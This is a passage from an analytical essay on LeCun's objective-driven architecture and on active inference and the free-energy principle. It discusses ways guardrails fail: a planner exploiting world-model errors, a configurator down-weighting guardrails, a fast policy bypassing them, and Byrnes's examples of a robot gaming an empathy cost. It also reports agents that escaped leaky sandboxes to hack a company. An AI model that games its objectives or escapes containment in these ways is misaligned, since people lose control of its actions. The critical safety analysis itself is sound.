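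An agent can't plan a long journey one muscle movement at a time, so LeCun proposes hierarchical planning. His example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. A high-level world model makes coarse predictions, such as being at the airport, and the planner at that level minimises the distance to Paris. The first predicted state becomes the goal for the level below, which works out how to reach the airport, and so on down to standing up from the chair. Guardrails apply at every level. In 2022 LeCun described hierarchical planning as largely unsolved and called the configurator, which has to break tasks into subgoals, the "most mysterious" part of the proposal.

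Because planning is slow, the design also has a fast mode. The agent plans a task many times, then trains a policy network to produce similar actions directly from the current state. LeCun compares the fast mode to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and planning to System 2.

### Training a JEPA

Planning depends on Enc and Pred, which LeCun wants the agent to learn mostly by observation. His proposed method is the JEPA. One encoder turns the video so far, x, into a representation s_x, and another turns what came next, y, into s_y. A predictor estimates s_y from s_x with the help of z, and a world model for planning also takes the action as an input. The energy is the prediction error:

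E(x,y,z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D measures how far apart two representations are. If the video shows a car approaching a fork, the representations might keep its position and speed but drop the texture of the pavement, while z records whether the car went left or right. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, compare this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking any of its molecules.

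A JEPA trained only to reduce its prediction error can collapse. Both encoders can output the same constant, such as a row of zeros, for every video. The predictor then outputs that constant too, so the error is zero, but the representation carries no information about the world. A model that predicts pixels can't fail this way because the pixels are given, whereas training a JEPA changes the target as well as the prediction. A JEPA can also collapse if z can hold as much information as s_y, because the predictor can then copy the answer from z and ignore the past. Engineers prevent this by restricting z, for instance to a few possible values.

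One way to prevent constant outputs is to show the model mismatched pairs of x and y and train it to give them a high energy. LeCun rejects these contrastive methods because the number of mismatched pairs needed can grow exponentially with the size of the representation. He prefers regularisers, which are extra terms in the training loss that keep the representation informative. VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation), which he developed with Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce, has a loss of roughly this form:

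L = prediction error + λ Σ_j max(0, γ − std_j) + μ Σ_(i≠j) cov_ij²

Here std_j is the standard deviation of the j-th component across a batch of examples, cov_ij is the covariance of two components, and λ and μ set the strength of the two added terms. The first term penalises any component that varies less than the threshold γ, so a constant output incurs the full penalty on every component. The second term penalises components that duplicate one another. Without it, the encoder could avoid the first penalty by repeating a single fact, such as the brightness of the image, in every component.

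Zero covariance doesn't guarantee that two components are independent. If the data points lie evenly around a circle, the two coordinates have zero covariance, yet knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), a newer and stricter regulariser, pushes the whole set of representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction (LeCun, 2026, *World Models*). Checking for this shape directly in hundreds of dimensions would be hard, so SIGReg projects the points onto many lines and pushes the distribution on each line towards a bell curve. The method relies on the fact that a cloud must be an isotropic Gaussian if its projection onto every possible line is the same bell curve. LeCun's collaborators used SIGReg to train LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that plans.

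Other JEPAs, including the video model V-JEPA, avoid collapse by distillation, in which an encoder learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. LeCun concedes in his 2024 slides that researchers don't fully understand why this works.

All these methods keep the representation from becoming empty, but none of them favours information that matters for safety. A JEPA tends to discard what it can't predict, so it may lose information about a toddler in a kitchen, whose movements are hard to predict. LeCun's 2022 paper describes a partial remedy: engineers can train extra outputs to predict relevant variables, which pressures the representation to retain them, but they have to know in advance which variables those are.

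### Why LeCun thinks guardrails make an agent safe

LeCun contrasts his design with language models, which produce one token (a word or part of a word) after another. In the 2024 lecture he argued that these models are uncontrollable because errors compound. If each token has a probability e of making the answer incorrect, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about 0.004%.

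This argument is weak. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, which fits poorly with systems that now rival experts at programming. The argument also applies in part to LeCun's own planner, which feeds each predicted state back into the world model to predict the next. His agent limits the accumulated error by observing the world again after each action, but a language model does something similar when it runs its code and reads the error message.

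LeCun's argument about where the safety rules sit is better. Developers make a language model safer by fine-tuning it, which is further training that changes its general tendencies, but an unusual prompt can still draw out behaviour that the training was meant to remove. In an objective-driven agent, a guardrail is a term in a sum that the agent calculates for every plan it considers. Further training can change the world model and the critic but not the guardrail. LeCun therefore calls such systems safe "by design not by fine-tuning" in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

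In August 2025 LeCun went further and proposed building the limits into the architecture of AI systems, so that "the only actions they can take" serve goals that people have set and stay within the guardrails (TechSpot, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*). He regards submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails, to which designers would add many simple ones, such as not running people over. He doesn't expect AI to develop a drive for power on its own, because he sees no link between intelligence and a desire to dominate, even in people.

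The design gives safety rules a definite place, where people can inspect them and learning can't weaken them. However, the agent minimises the cost it predicts, which can differ from the cost its actions bring about, and most objections concern that difference.

### Guardrails in a learned representation

A guardrail for empathy has to recognise suffering, whereas one against overheating can use a thermometer. LeCun's paper covers this in a few phrases about finding human pain unpleasant and human joy rewarding. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) tried to fill in the details. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers would train a network on the ratings, freeze it and install it as an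 intrinsic cost.

Byrnes argues that this wouldn't make the robot kind. People strapped to beds on a permanent heroin drip, thanking the robot for it, might get excellent ratings. The robot might also learn that films of happy people lower its cost, start making its own, and discover odd visual textures that score better than any real person could. Freezing the network stops it from drifting but also leaves its mistakes uncorrected.

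A reader objected that the intrinsic cost receives the world model's representation, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease one of the problems but would make labelling harder, because people would have to judge lists of numbers whose meaning they don't know. The representation also changes as the agent learns. If a frozen guardrail treats the seventeenth number in the list as the distance to the nearest person, and further training moves that information elsewhere, the guardrail will stop protecting people even though its code hasn't changed. A suggestion in another comment was to update the world model only between versions and recheck the guardrails each time. This would probably work, but the agent would lose much of the on-the-job learning that LeCun wants.

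Searching for a low-cost plan makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets the lowest predicted cost because the world model is wrong about it. An agent that compares 100 random plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, while an agent that compares 100,000 is almost certain to find one and will choose it. More computing power can therefore make the agent less safe unless the world model improves too. In the knife example, if the encoder fails to detect the person, the direct route has a total cost of 0, and the guardrail doesn't stop the robot from taking it.

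LeCun accepts that this problem is open. His 2024 list of problems to solve includes planning with inaccurate world models and "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space". In the conversation with Manyika, he says future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are. Such an agent could add a cost for uncertain plans. Byrnes sees some promise in penalising unfamiliar plans but warns that the obvious versions would severely impair an agent's ability to learn and invent. The penalty would also discourage something LeCun suggests in the same conversation, that the agent try actions with uncertain results out of curiosity. It would also miss cases in which the model rates a wrong prediction as reliable.

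### What a fixed cost leaves adjustable

The guardrails are fixed, but the critic and the world model, which also affect the agent's behaviour, can change. The critic estimates every cost beyond the planning horizon, so if the agent simulates ten steps, a plan can satisfy all the guardrails in those steps and cause harm on the eleventh. Whether the agent avoids that harm depends on what the critic has learned from past episodes, and Byrnes points out that an agent able to invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything in its past. LeCun would use reinforcement learning to correct the critic or the world model when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. Because this correction comes after the mistake, it is acceptable for minor errors, such as dropping an egg, but not for irreversible accidents.

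The configurator could also weaken a guardrail without changing the guardrail itself. In the 2022 formula it sets the weights on the intrinsic costs, so it could set the guardrail's weight close to zero. LeCun warned that complex adjustment of these costs might make the basic drives hard to control. He suggested keeping that adjustment simple and giving the configurator more freedom over the critic. A designer could go further and prevent the configurator from changing the guardrail weights.

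The fast mode is harder to reconcile with the claim that the agent can act only towards its objectives. Here the policy network picks an action without using the world model or the cost, so guardrails affect its choice only through the planned actions it learned to copy. In a situation unlike its training, it could break a rule that the planner would have followed. Brown University (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". He was promoting world models, but the remark also applies to the fast mode of his own design. An agent could check each fast action against the guardrails first, but this would make it slower.

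People can remove guardrails too. LeCun wants AI platforms to be open source, with shared guardrails, but anyone who has the code can delete a guardrail's term from the agent's total cost. His answer in 2024 was that the "Good Guys' AI police" would take down harmful systems. This assumes that the police will have the stronger AI, which the agent's design doesn't guarantee.

LeCun expects engineers to succeed at alignment by trial and error in sandboxes (closed test environments). He compares writing objectives for AI to making laws for people and companies, and Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he likens the level of risk to that of air travel. These comparisons make it plausible that guardrails could improve with experience. But they also imply that the first versions will have faults, as laws and early aircraft did, so they support a more modest claim than "safe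 by construction".

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun told Fortune he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If he is right, better engineering could have prevented the incident. But an agent that minimises a cost also does exactly what its designers asked, including whatever they failed to rule out. LeCun's plan for finding those omissions depends on sandboxes that contain the agent.

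### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the company as based in Paris, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that it has $1.03 billion in funding. Its stated aim is to build agents that plan with world models, learn from any kind of sensor data and are "controllable and safe".

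In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises his remarks, adds that the company has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships.

Researchers have built some parts of the 2022 design. JEPAs such as V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel can plan simple physical tasks, but LeCun still presented the complete architecture as a long-term vision in his April 2026 slides. The slides also show DINO-WM, a world model that plans robot movements. Its only cost is the distance between the predicted final state and the target, and it has no guardrails.

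## Whether a goal prior is a cost in other notation

DINO-WM's goal is to minimize a distance, while an active inference agent's goal is to match a probability distribution. A logarithm converts one kind of goal into the other, so much of the apparent difference between the two designs could be notation.

### Translating in both directions

The cost that corresponds to a goal prior is

cost(o) = −ln P*(o)

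In the maze with the food sign, this is the negative pragmatic value of each observation. An outcome with a probability of zero has an infinite cost, which is the same as an absolute constraint. The inverse is

P*(o) = exp(−cost(o)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to one. The three plans of the robot with the knife had total costs of 10, 1 and 4. If each plan has a single certain result, the corresponding goal prior gives 0.0001 to passing the person, 0.952 to going around the table and 0.047 to staying put. Costs that add become probabilities that multiply, so a task cost plus a guardrail cost corresponds to the product of two priors.

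Converting a cost into a prior requires dividing by a normalizing constant Z, which adds ln Z to the cost of every step. This can change how a short plan ranks against a long one, but not how plans with the same number of steps rank against each other. Z must also be finite. For example, a robot on an infinite plain can have a cost function that is zero everywhere, but that function has no equivalent prior, because a probability distribution can't be uniform over an infinite area.

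Active inference researchers routinely translate between goal priors and costs. Torresan and colleagues observe that researchers commonly treat reward as the desired observation when they run active inference agents in reinforcement learning environments. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes expected free energy as information gain with "costs or constraints" added.

In the maze, a planner that minimises only the translated cost also reads the sign first if its plan can branch on what the sign shows. Reading the sign first has a cost of 2.81, compared with 3.22 for guessing. LeCun's basic planning cycle searches over fixed sequences of actions, so it would guess an arm, but a tree search could include plans that branch on the sign.

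### A sign about the weather

A second sign shows how the two agents differ. It says whether it is raining outside, which is unrelated to the food, and both readings are equally likely. The robot has one spare step to look at either this sign or a blank wall. P* assigns the same probability to seeing the wall as to each reading of the sign.

Suppose a robot can look at a wall or at a sign that shows which of two equally likely kinds of weather to expect, and its goal prior makes each reading of the sign as probable as the wall. A planner that minimises cost is indifferent between the two options. Expected free energy favours the sign by ln 2, or 0.693, because the robot learns the weather from it. The robot keeps choosing the sign until the designer changes the prior to make each reading less than half as probable as the wall.

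A cost defined only on observations cannot reproduce this behaviour. Once the robot knows the weather, it learns nothing from seeing the same reading on the sign again, so the value of an observation depends on what the robot already believes. LeCun's list of intrinsic drives includes curiosity, but a curiosity cost of this kind would have to depend on the agent's beliefs as well as on outcomes.

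The value of looking at the sign also depends on the model. If the designer left the weather out of the hidden states, the robot treats the sign's two readings as random noise, and looking at the sign has no epistemic value.

### Control as inference

Control as inference, a method from reinforcement learning, also turns goals into probabilities. The designer adds a yes-or-no variable for success to the model and sets the probability of success to exp(−cost). A cost of 0 makes success certain, and a cost of 1 gives it a probability of about 0.37. The agent then reasons as if it had observed success and infers which actions are probable given that observation.

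In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) put active inference and control as inference into common notation. Active inference encodes the goal in a prior over observations, whereas control as inference encodes it in the likelihood of success. When they moved the goal in active inference from the prior to the likelihood, its objective became identical to that of control as inference for problems where the agent always sees the true state. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derived an equivalent of active inference from optimal control with hidden states. Some engineers now class active inference as a form of control as inference, for example in *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026).

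A difference remains when part of the state is hidden. Control as inference penalises ambiguity but gives no credit for expected information. For a fixed plan with the same cost, its score is the average cost plus the ambiguity. Expected free energy is lower than this by the entropy of the forecast observations. The weather sign shows the effect:

| Score compared with looking at the wall (lower is better) | Sign, weather in the model | Sign, weather left out |
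|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | 0 | 0 |
| Control as inference | 0 | +0.693 |
| Expected free energy | −0.693 | 0 |

The control-as-inference agent doesn't seek information about the weather, and it avoids a flicker that it can't explain. It does explore, because its objective usually includes a term that favours varied actions, but Millidge and colleagues point out that this exploration is random.

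Conditioning on success can also make an agent reckless. Suppose the robot with the knife can go around the table at a guaranteed cost of 1, or go through a doorway that is equally likely to be clear, at a cost of 0, or to have someone standing in it, at a cost of 10. The average costs are 1 and 5, so a planner that minimises average cost goes around the table. But if the probability of success is e^−cost, it averages 0.37 around the table and 0.50 through the doorway. An agent that chooses the route that best explains success therefore takes the doorway, in effect assuming that it will be clear. Millidge and colleagues prevent this by fixing the agent's beliefs about how states change, so that inference can adjust only the actions. The agent then averages the cost itself and goes around the table. Writing a goal as a probability preserves the ranking of plans only if the agent averages −ln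 P*. If it averages P* and then takes the logarithm, it can favour a risky plan with a higher average cost.

### When the agents make the same choices

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, proved the connection with Bellman's principle mentioned earlier. The proof covers fixed action sequences when planning one step ahead, and the recursive scheme over any finite horizon. It assumes that the states and actions are finite in number, that the agent already knows the transition probabilities and the reward function, and that the goal prior puts all its weight on the paths with the highest reward.

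The last condition matters most. Suppose the designer multiplies every cost by a number β before converting it into P*. A larger β sharpens the prior but leaves the value of learning the weather at 0.693. If looking at the sign has a cost 0.1 higher than looking at the wall, the robot looks at the sign when β is 1 and stops once β passes about 7. If the two costs are equal, the robot prefers the sign at every β, but it loses no reward by looking.

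When the goal prior P* is only moderately peaked, the two agents can disagree even if nothing is hidden. For an agent that always sees the true state, Da Costa and colleagues define expected free energy as risk alone, which measures how far the predicted states diverge from P*. Suppose P* gives 0.8 to having food and 0.2 to having none. A robot that minimises expected cost, defined as −ln P*, prefers a dispenser that always works to one that fails one time in five, because the expected costs are 0.22 and 0.50. But the unreliable dispenser matches P* exactly, so it has the lower risk. If the designer raises the P* of food to 0.99, the reliable dispenser has the lower risk, at 0.01 against 0.43. A designer who writes 0.8 to mean "strongly preferred" has therefore set the active inference agent a target of having food 80% of the time.

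*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020), which Friston co-wrote with researchers from Google Brain and DeepMind, offers a broader framework. In it, an agent reduces a single divergence between the actual distribution of its inputs and internal variables and a target distribution. Setting the target to exp(reward)/Z gives ordinary reinforcement learning. The target doesn't have to add up to one, and Hafner and colleagues note that an unnormalised target can be read as an energy-based model, the kind LeCun uses.

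In their framework, an agent seeks information when its target describes how inputs depend on internal variables, such as beliefs about hidden states. If the target treats inputs and internal variables as independent, or contains only a reward, the information term disappears. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) makes a related distinction between evidence objectives, which maximize the probability of observations under the goal prior, and divergence objectives, which minimize the difference between the whole distribution of observations and that prior. On either account, writing the goal as a probability doesn't by itself make an agent seek information.

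Hafner and colleagues report no experiments. They acknowledge that their divergence can trivially describe any system that has settled into a stable pattern, because one can take the system's own behaviour as the target. Showing that an agent fits the framework therefore reveals little about the agent. The framework is more useful for comparing objectives that designers have already written down.

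### The dispute over where expected free energy comes from

Supporters of active inference prize epistemic value because they think it follows from the same principle as perception. The usual argument is that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to choose policies that will keep free energy low, so its prior over policies should favour a low G. In practice, as Torresan and colleagues describe, the designer sets that prior to the softmax of −G. Some introductions omit the justification, such as *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024), which explicitly leaves the derivation and motivation of G outside its scope.

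Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, found a gap in the argument. They kept the form of variational free energy and averaged it over the observations that a policy should produce. They called the result the free energy of the future, or FEF. Side by side, the two scores are

FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s)]

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s)]

where p̃ is the generative model with the goal written into it. FEF contains the agent's belief after the observation, and G contains its belief before. The difference between them is exactly the epistemic value, so G equals FEF minus epistemic value. Curiosity enters through the choice of which belief to put in the formula.

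If the agent's inference is exact and the goal is a prior over observations, FEF reduces to the average of −ln P*(o), which is the translated cost. The planner that minimises only cost can therefore more justifiably be described as extending variational free energy into the future. In the maze, its scores for the two plans, 2.81 and 3.22, are their FEF values.

Millidge and colleagues go further and describe an FEF agent as one that explores as little as possible. That description depends on writing the goal into the likelihood p̃(o|s), which leaves the information gain in the formula with a plus sign. If the goal is instead a prior over observations, as in the maze, the information terms cancel and the agent is merely indifferent to information.

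They also object that G, unlike variational free energy, is not an upper bound on surprise. With exact inference, G is never higher than the average surprise under the goal prior, so a policy can have a low G because it is informative, even if its outcomes are unlikely under P*, as when the robot accepts a slightly worse outcome to learn the weather. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) had stated the opposite, that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of a future state. In the discrete-time setting that Millidge and colleagues analyse, this is true only if the error in the agent's inference is larger than the information it gains, which they expect to be rare.

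None of this makes G a bad objective, as they acknowledge. They proposed using the divergence between the agent's forecast and its goal-biased model instead. This objective has the same epistemic term as G and becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation arrives, but it drops the penalty for ambiguity. A robot using it would prefer the weather sign by 0.693 even if the weather was missing from its model and the readings were pure noise.

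An answer came from a group at Eindhoven University of Technology. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, started from a generative model and a prior over preferred states, then multiplied them by further "epistemic priors". Two of these are

p̃(π) ∝ exp(H[q(s|π)])  and  p̃(s) ∝ exp(−H[q(o|s)])

and a third rewards learning about the model's parameters. Free energy contains the negative logarithm of every prior. The first one therefore subtracts the entropy of the forecast states, which turns the average cost into risk, and the second adds ambiguity. The total free energy is then the average G of the policies plus a complexity term, which penalises beliefs that depart from the model's own predictions.

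The algebra is sound, but it only partly answers the objection. In ordinary variational inference, the model stays fixed while the belief q changes, which is why free energy bounds surprise. The epistemic priors are built from q, so the model changes with the belief. The same method would work for any score, since multiplying the model by exp(−score) puts that score into the free energy. The theorem shows that an agent can minimise G by variational inference, but not that an agent which minimises free energy must have these priors.

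The practical case for the construction is better. De Vries and colleagues want a single algorithm for perception and planning that still gives a robot a usable answer if the robot interrupts it at any moment. De Vries makes this a central argument for building robots on active inference.

In a later version of the paper, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) tested the epistemic priors in a T-maze with a cue that revealed which arm held the reward. The planner with the priors visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Two planners without them never visited the cue and found the reward 48% and 52% of the time. Nuijten et al. conclude that the priors are necessary for gathering information.

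In the T-maze experiment, planners could base later moves on where they would be, but not on what the cue would show. Visiting the cue therefore couldn't improve the rest of the plan, and only a bonus for information could make the visit worthwhile. A planner that minimized only cost, but could plan different moves for each possible cue reading, would have had a reason to visit the cue without a bonus.

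Nuijten and colleagues also tested planners in DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent sees only the nine squares around it and has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Planners with and without the epistemic priors both succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes. The planner without the priors had a correction that stops it from planning as if it will be lucky, which is the fault that sent the robot through the doorway. A third planner with neither the priors nor the correction succeeded in 4%, so handling chance correctly mattered far more in this task than seeking information.

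### When a JEPA's training loss is a free energy

In *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026) extend the translation beyond goals to the world model, asking whether the loss that trains a JEPA is a variational free energy.

Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, and a JEPA's loss is a prediction error plus a regulariser that prevents collapse. Arnez and Gomez-Villa match the terms as follows:

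1. They treat the encoder's output z and the predictor's output ẑ as the centres of two bell curves with fixed spreads. The divergence between the curves is then ‖ẑ − z‖²/2σ² plus a constant, so the prediction error plays the part of complexity.
2. Accuracy normally measures how well the model predicts raw observations, which a JEPA never does. They replace it with the amount of information that the representation carries about the input.
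3. For an encoder without randomness this amount is infinite. They therefore imagine a little noise of constant size added to the output, after which the information equals the entropy of the representations minus a constant.

The regulariser must then keep that entropy high, and the correspondence depends on whether it measures entropy correctly. VICReg uses only variances and covariances. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with given variances and covariances, so VICReg's implied estimate can be too high but never too low. An overestimate makes the calculated free energy too low, so it may no longer be an upper bound on surprise.

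One example is a set of representations that fill a cube evenly. VICReg gives it the same score as a Gaussian cloud with the same variances, although the cube's entropy is lower by about 0.18 per dimension. In the 192 dimensions that LeWorldModel uses, the entropy would be overestimated by about 34. SIGReg removes this error by pushing the representations into an isotropic Gaussian, whose entropy can be calculated from a formula.

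The loss is an exact free energy if the imaginary noise acceptably describes the encoder, SIGReg has fully succeeded, and the data and the number of test projections are unlimited. Real JEPAs add no such noise and train on finite data. Arnez and Gomez-Villa argue that the correspondence weakens gradually as SIGReg falls short of its target. The proof checker Lean verified the algebraic core, so any doubt is about whether these assumptions describe real systems.

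JEPA planners usually score a plan by the squared distance ‖z − z_g‖² between a predicted representation and the goal's representation. The paper shows that this equals pragmatic value, up to a scale and a constant, if the goal prior is a bell curve centred on z_g. The equality follows from that choice of prior through the translation at the start of this section, since the negative logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance.

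SIGReg gives every direction of the representation the same scale, whereas VICReg sets only a minimum spread for each component. If the component for a robot's position varied twice as widely as the one for its grip, an error of the same relative size would add four times as much to the cost for position as for grip.

Equal scales don't guarantee that distance in the representation tracks distance in the world. To connect the two, Arnez and Gomez-Villa rely on a proof by Klindt and colleagues, but it covers representations with as many dimensions as the world has independent factors, and LeWorldModel's has far more. Distance is also the same in both directions, while many changes are harder to undo than to make. The distance between a whole egg and a broken one is the same whichever is the goal, but a robot can only turn the first into the second. Arnez and Gomez-Villa accept that the goal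 cost expresses a preference and can mislead a planner that uses it to estimate how much work remains.

Arnez and Gomez-Villa find one term in the rest of expected free energy that no current JEPA world model computes, the expected information about future states. In the maze, this term makes the weather sign attractive. They recommend adding it to turn a JEPA agent into a complete active inference agent. Under their noise assumption, the term measures only how varied the future representations would be, so a robot with this term would count as information any unpredictable flicker that its encoder preserves.

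The paper does find a counterpart for information about the model's parameters. PLDM, another JEPA planner, trains several predictors and measures how much they disagree. Expected free energy subtracts this disagreement, which makes uncertain plans more attractive, but the paper describes PLDM's term as an uncertainty cost that the planner adds. With a positive weight, the planner would avoid the plans that an active inference agent would favor for their information. This opposite use of the same quantity weakens the paper's claim that a JEPA's planning cost is expected free energy with one term missing.

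The paper reports no experiments but lists five predictions for others to test, including that planning costs will track actual success more closely under SIGReg than under VICReg. The difference may be small, because Randall Balestriero, LeCun and colleagues have shown that successfully trained JEPAs learn roughly Gaussian representations anyway.

*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) builds probabilities directly into the architecture. Its predictor outputs a distribution over future representations, whereas an ordinary JEPA outputs a single guess, so the probabilities don't have to be recovered afterwards by assuming noise. VJEPA is closer to active inference in how it represents uncertainty but further from it as an agent. Huang deliberately leaves out the likelihood of raw observations, preferences and policy evaluation, and describes the result as a model of how beliefs change.

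An extension called BJEPA reintroduces goals by multiplying the learned forecast by a separate prior, which can encode a goal or a physical constraint. Since multiplying probabilities adds their negative logarithms, this is equivalent to adding a cost to the forecast's energy, and an engineer can replace the goal without retraining the dynamics. But the product is not a forecast. If the dynamics assign a 10% chance to finding food and the goal prior assigns it 80%, the normalised product assigns it 31%. An agent that treated this as a prediction would be too optimistic about its plan, so an agent needs to keep the original forecast too. Huang tested both models on a small simulated system with distracting noise, which they filtered out better than models that reconstruct their inputs. The experiment measured what the representations retained and involved no planning.

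### What the translation leaves different

A planner that minimises cost behaves the same if its designer doubles every cost. For an active inference agent, doubling the costs squares the goal prior (and rescales it to add up to one), which halves the weight of information relative to the goal, so its designer has to get the size of the preferences right as well as their order. At a cost of 10, the guardrail on the knife has about as much weight as learning the results of 14 coin tosses. If P* were zero, no amount of information could outweigh the guardrail.

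The two notations also differ in how they score outcomes the designer forgot. In a sum of costs, an outcome that no term covers has zero cost, so it scores as well as the best outcome on the list. If the designer of the robot with the knife never thought of hot soup, carrying soup over a child's head adds no cost. In a goal prior written as a list of probabilities, a forgotten outcome has zero probability and therefore infinite cost, so the robot avoids it. If every available plan leads to a forgotten outcome, the robot has no way to choose between them.

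The two notations differ in how they treat forgotten outcomes by default, and an engineer can change either default, for example by penalizing anything unfamiliar in the cost function or reserving a little probability for it in the prior. An engineer who derives P* from a cost function also inherits its default. Neither default helps if the world model fails to distinguish the forgotten outcome from a familiar one, because the robot then scores the soup as if it were an empty tray.

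## What the free-energy principle establishes about artificial agents

Designers can largely translate goal priors into costs and back, so any firmer foundation for active inference than for LeCun's design must come from something other than notation. Supporters look for it in the free-energy principle. If every system that persists behaves as if it minimised free energy, they can present active inference as applied physics, while a sum of costs looks like one engineer's choice among many.

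### From persisting to inferring

The argument depends on the Markov blanket, the boundary of sensory and active states, which has to separate a system from its surroundings statistically. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, write the condition as

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

where μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket. For someone who already knows the state of the blanket, the inside carries no further information about the outside. The usual example is a cell's membrane. In a robot, the blanket would be the signals from its sensors and the forces of its motors, and the internal states would be the contents of its computer.

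Besides the blanket, the argument assumes the mixture of regular forces and noise and the stable long-run pattern that de Vries lists. The route from there to inference has three steps:

1. Split the regular forces into a part that pushes the system towards more probable states and a part that circulates it among equally probable ones. A marble in a shaken bowl moves in a similar way, rolling towards the bottom and circling the sides while the shaking scatters it.
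2. For each state of the blanket, pair the most probable internal state with the most probable external state. The internal state can then stand for a belief q about the outside, centred on its partner.
3. Show that the internal and active states move, on average, in the direction that lowers the free energy of q.

This kind of inference requires so little that even a stone can meet the requirements. The stone's surface is a blanket between its core and the air. Suppose that for every degree the surface is above its average temperature, the air is most likely 2 degrees above its own average and the core half a degree above its own. The air's most likely deviation is then four times the core's, so the core "encodes" an estimate of the air temperature.

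*On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022) includes stones among the systems the principle covers, at least over suitable periods. It calls the family of theories built this way Bayesian mechanics. Friston points out in *The Physics of 'As If'* that the founding papers are full of phrases like "as if" and "appears to".

### Errors in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston and his collaborators had defined the Markov blanket in two ways. One definition requires that internal and external states never influence each other directly. The other requires that they be statistically independent given the sensory and active states. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, a system of four variables, the internal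 and external states have no direct influence on each other but still have a correlation of about 0.15 given any values of the sensory and active variables.

Memory is one way a robot can meet the causal condition but fail the statistical one. A robot that watched someone put an egg in a cupboard still has information about the egg after the door closes and its sensors no longer detect it. The contents of its computer are therefore correlated with the egg's position, even given every current sensor reading.

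Biehl and colleagues also disproved the central lemma of Friston's original version, which states that a suitable belief q always exists, by constructing systems that have none. Even where one exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the exact posterior. Friston had reasoned that the divergence between q and the posterior must be zero because its slope is zero, but a function can have zero slope at any value.

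Later versions avoid these counterexamples by making q depend on the most probable internal state for a given blanket, instead of the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept that their disproof doesn't apply to this different proposal, but they question what it means, because the most probable internal state depends only on the blanket. In the stone's case, a thermometer on the surface would estimate the air temperature at least as well as one in the core, so it's unclear why anyone should attribute the belief to the core.

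### How few systems qualify

Aguilera and colleagues checked the assumptions in the simplest systems that could satisfy them, which have linear forces, weak influences between variables and random noise. The last step of the argument requires both a Markov blanket and no circulation between the groups of variables. Few systems met both conditions. In those that did, neighbouring groups influenced each other equally strongly, which is unusual in living things and robots. A camera's signal, for example, depends on the light in a room but has no effect on it.

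A typical robot runs in a one-way loop, from the room to the sensors, then to the software, the motors and back to the room. According to the calculations, such a loop comes close to having a Markov blanket if the influences are weak, but it still fails the condition on circulation. Biehl and colleagues had reached a similar result using a different argument. If a system satisfies the causal definition and has no circulation between groups, its sensors can't directly affect its inside and its actions can't directly affect the outside. There then seems to be little reason to call these variables sensors and actions.

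The last step also concerns only averages. Suppose a robot's distance sensor gives the same reading when a swinging door is opening and when it is closing. The door's average velocity over all the moments with that reading is zero, even though the door is moving at each of them. The average leaves out the history needed to predict what the door will do next.

In simulations by Aguilera and colleagues, the path implied by the average drifted away from the system's real path, even when the noise was very small. When influences were weak, the two paths agreed only in a noiseless system that observed its surroundings without affecting them, which excludes any agent that acts.

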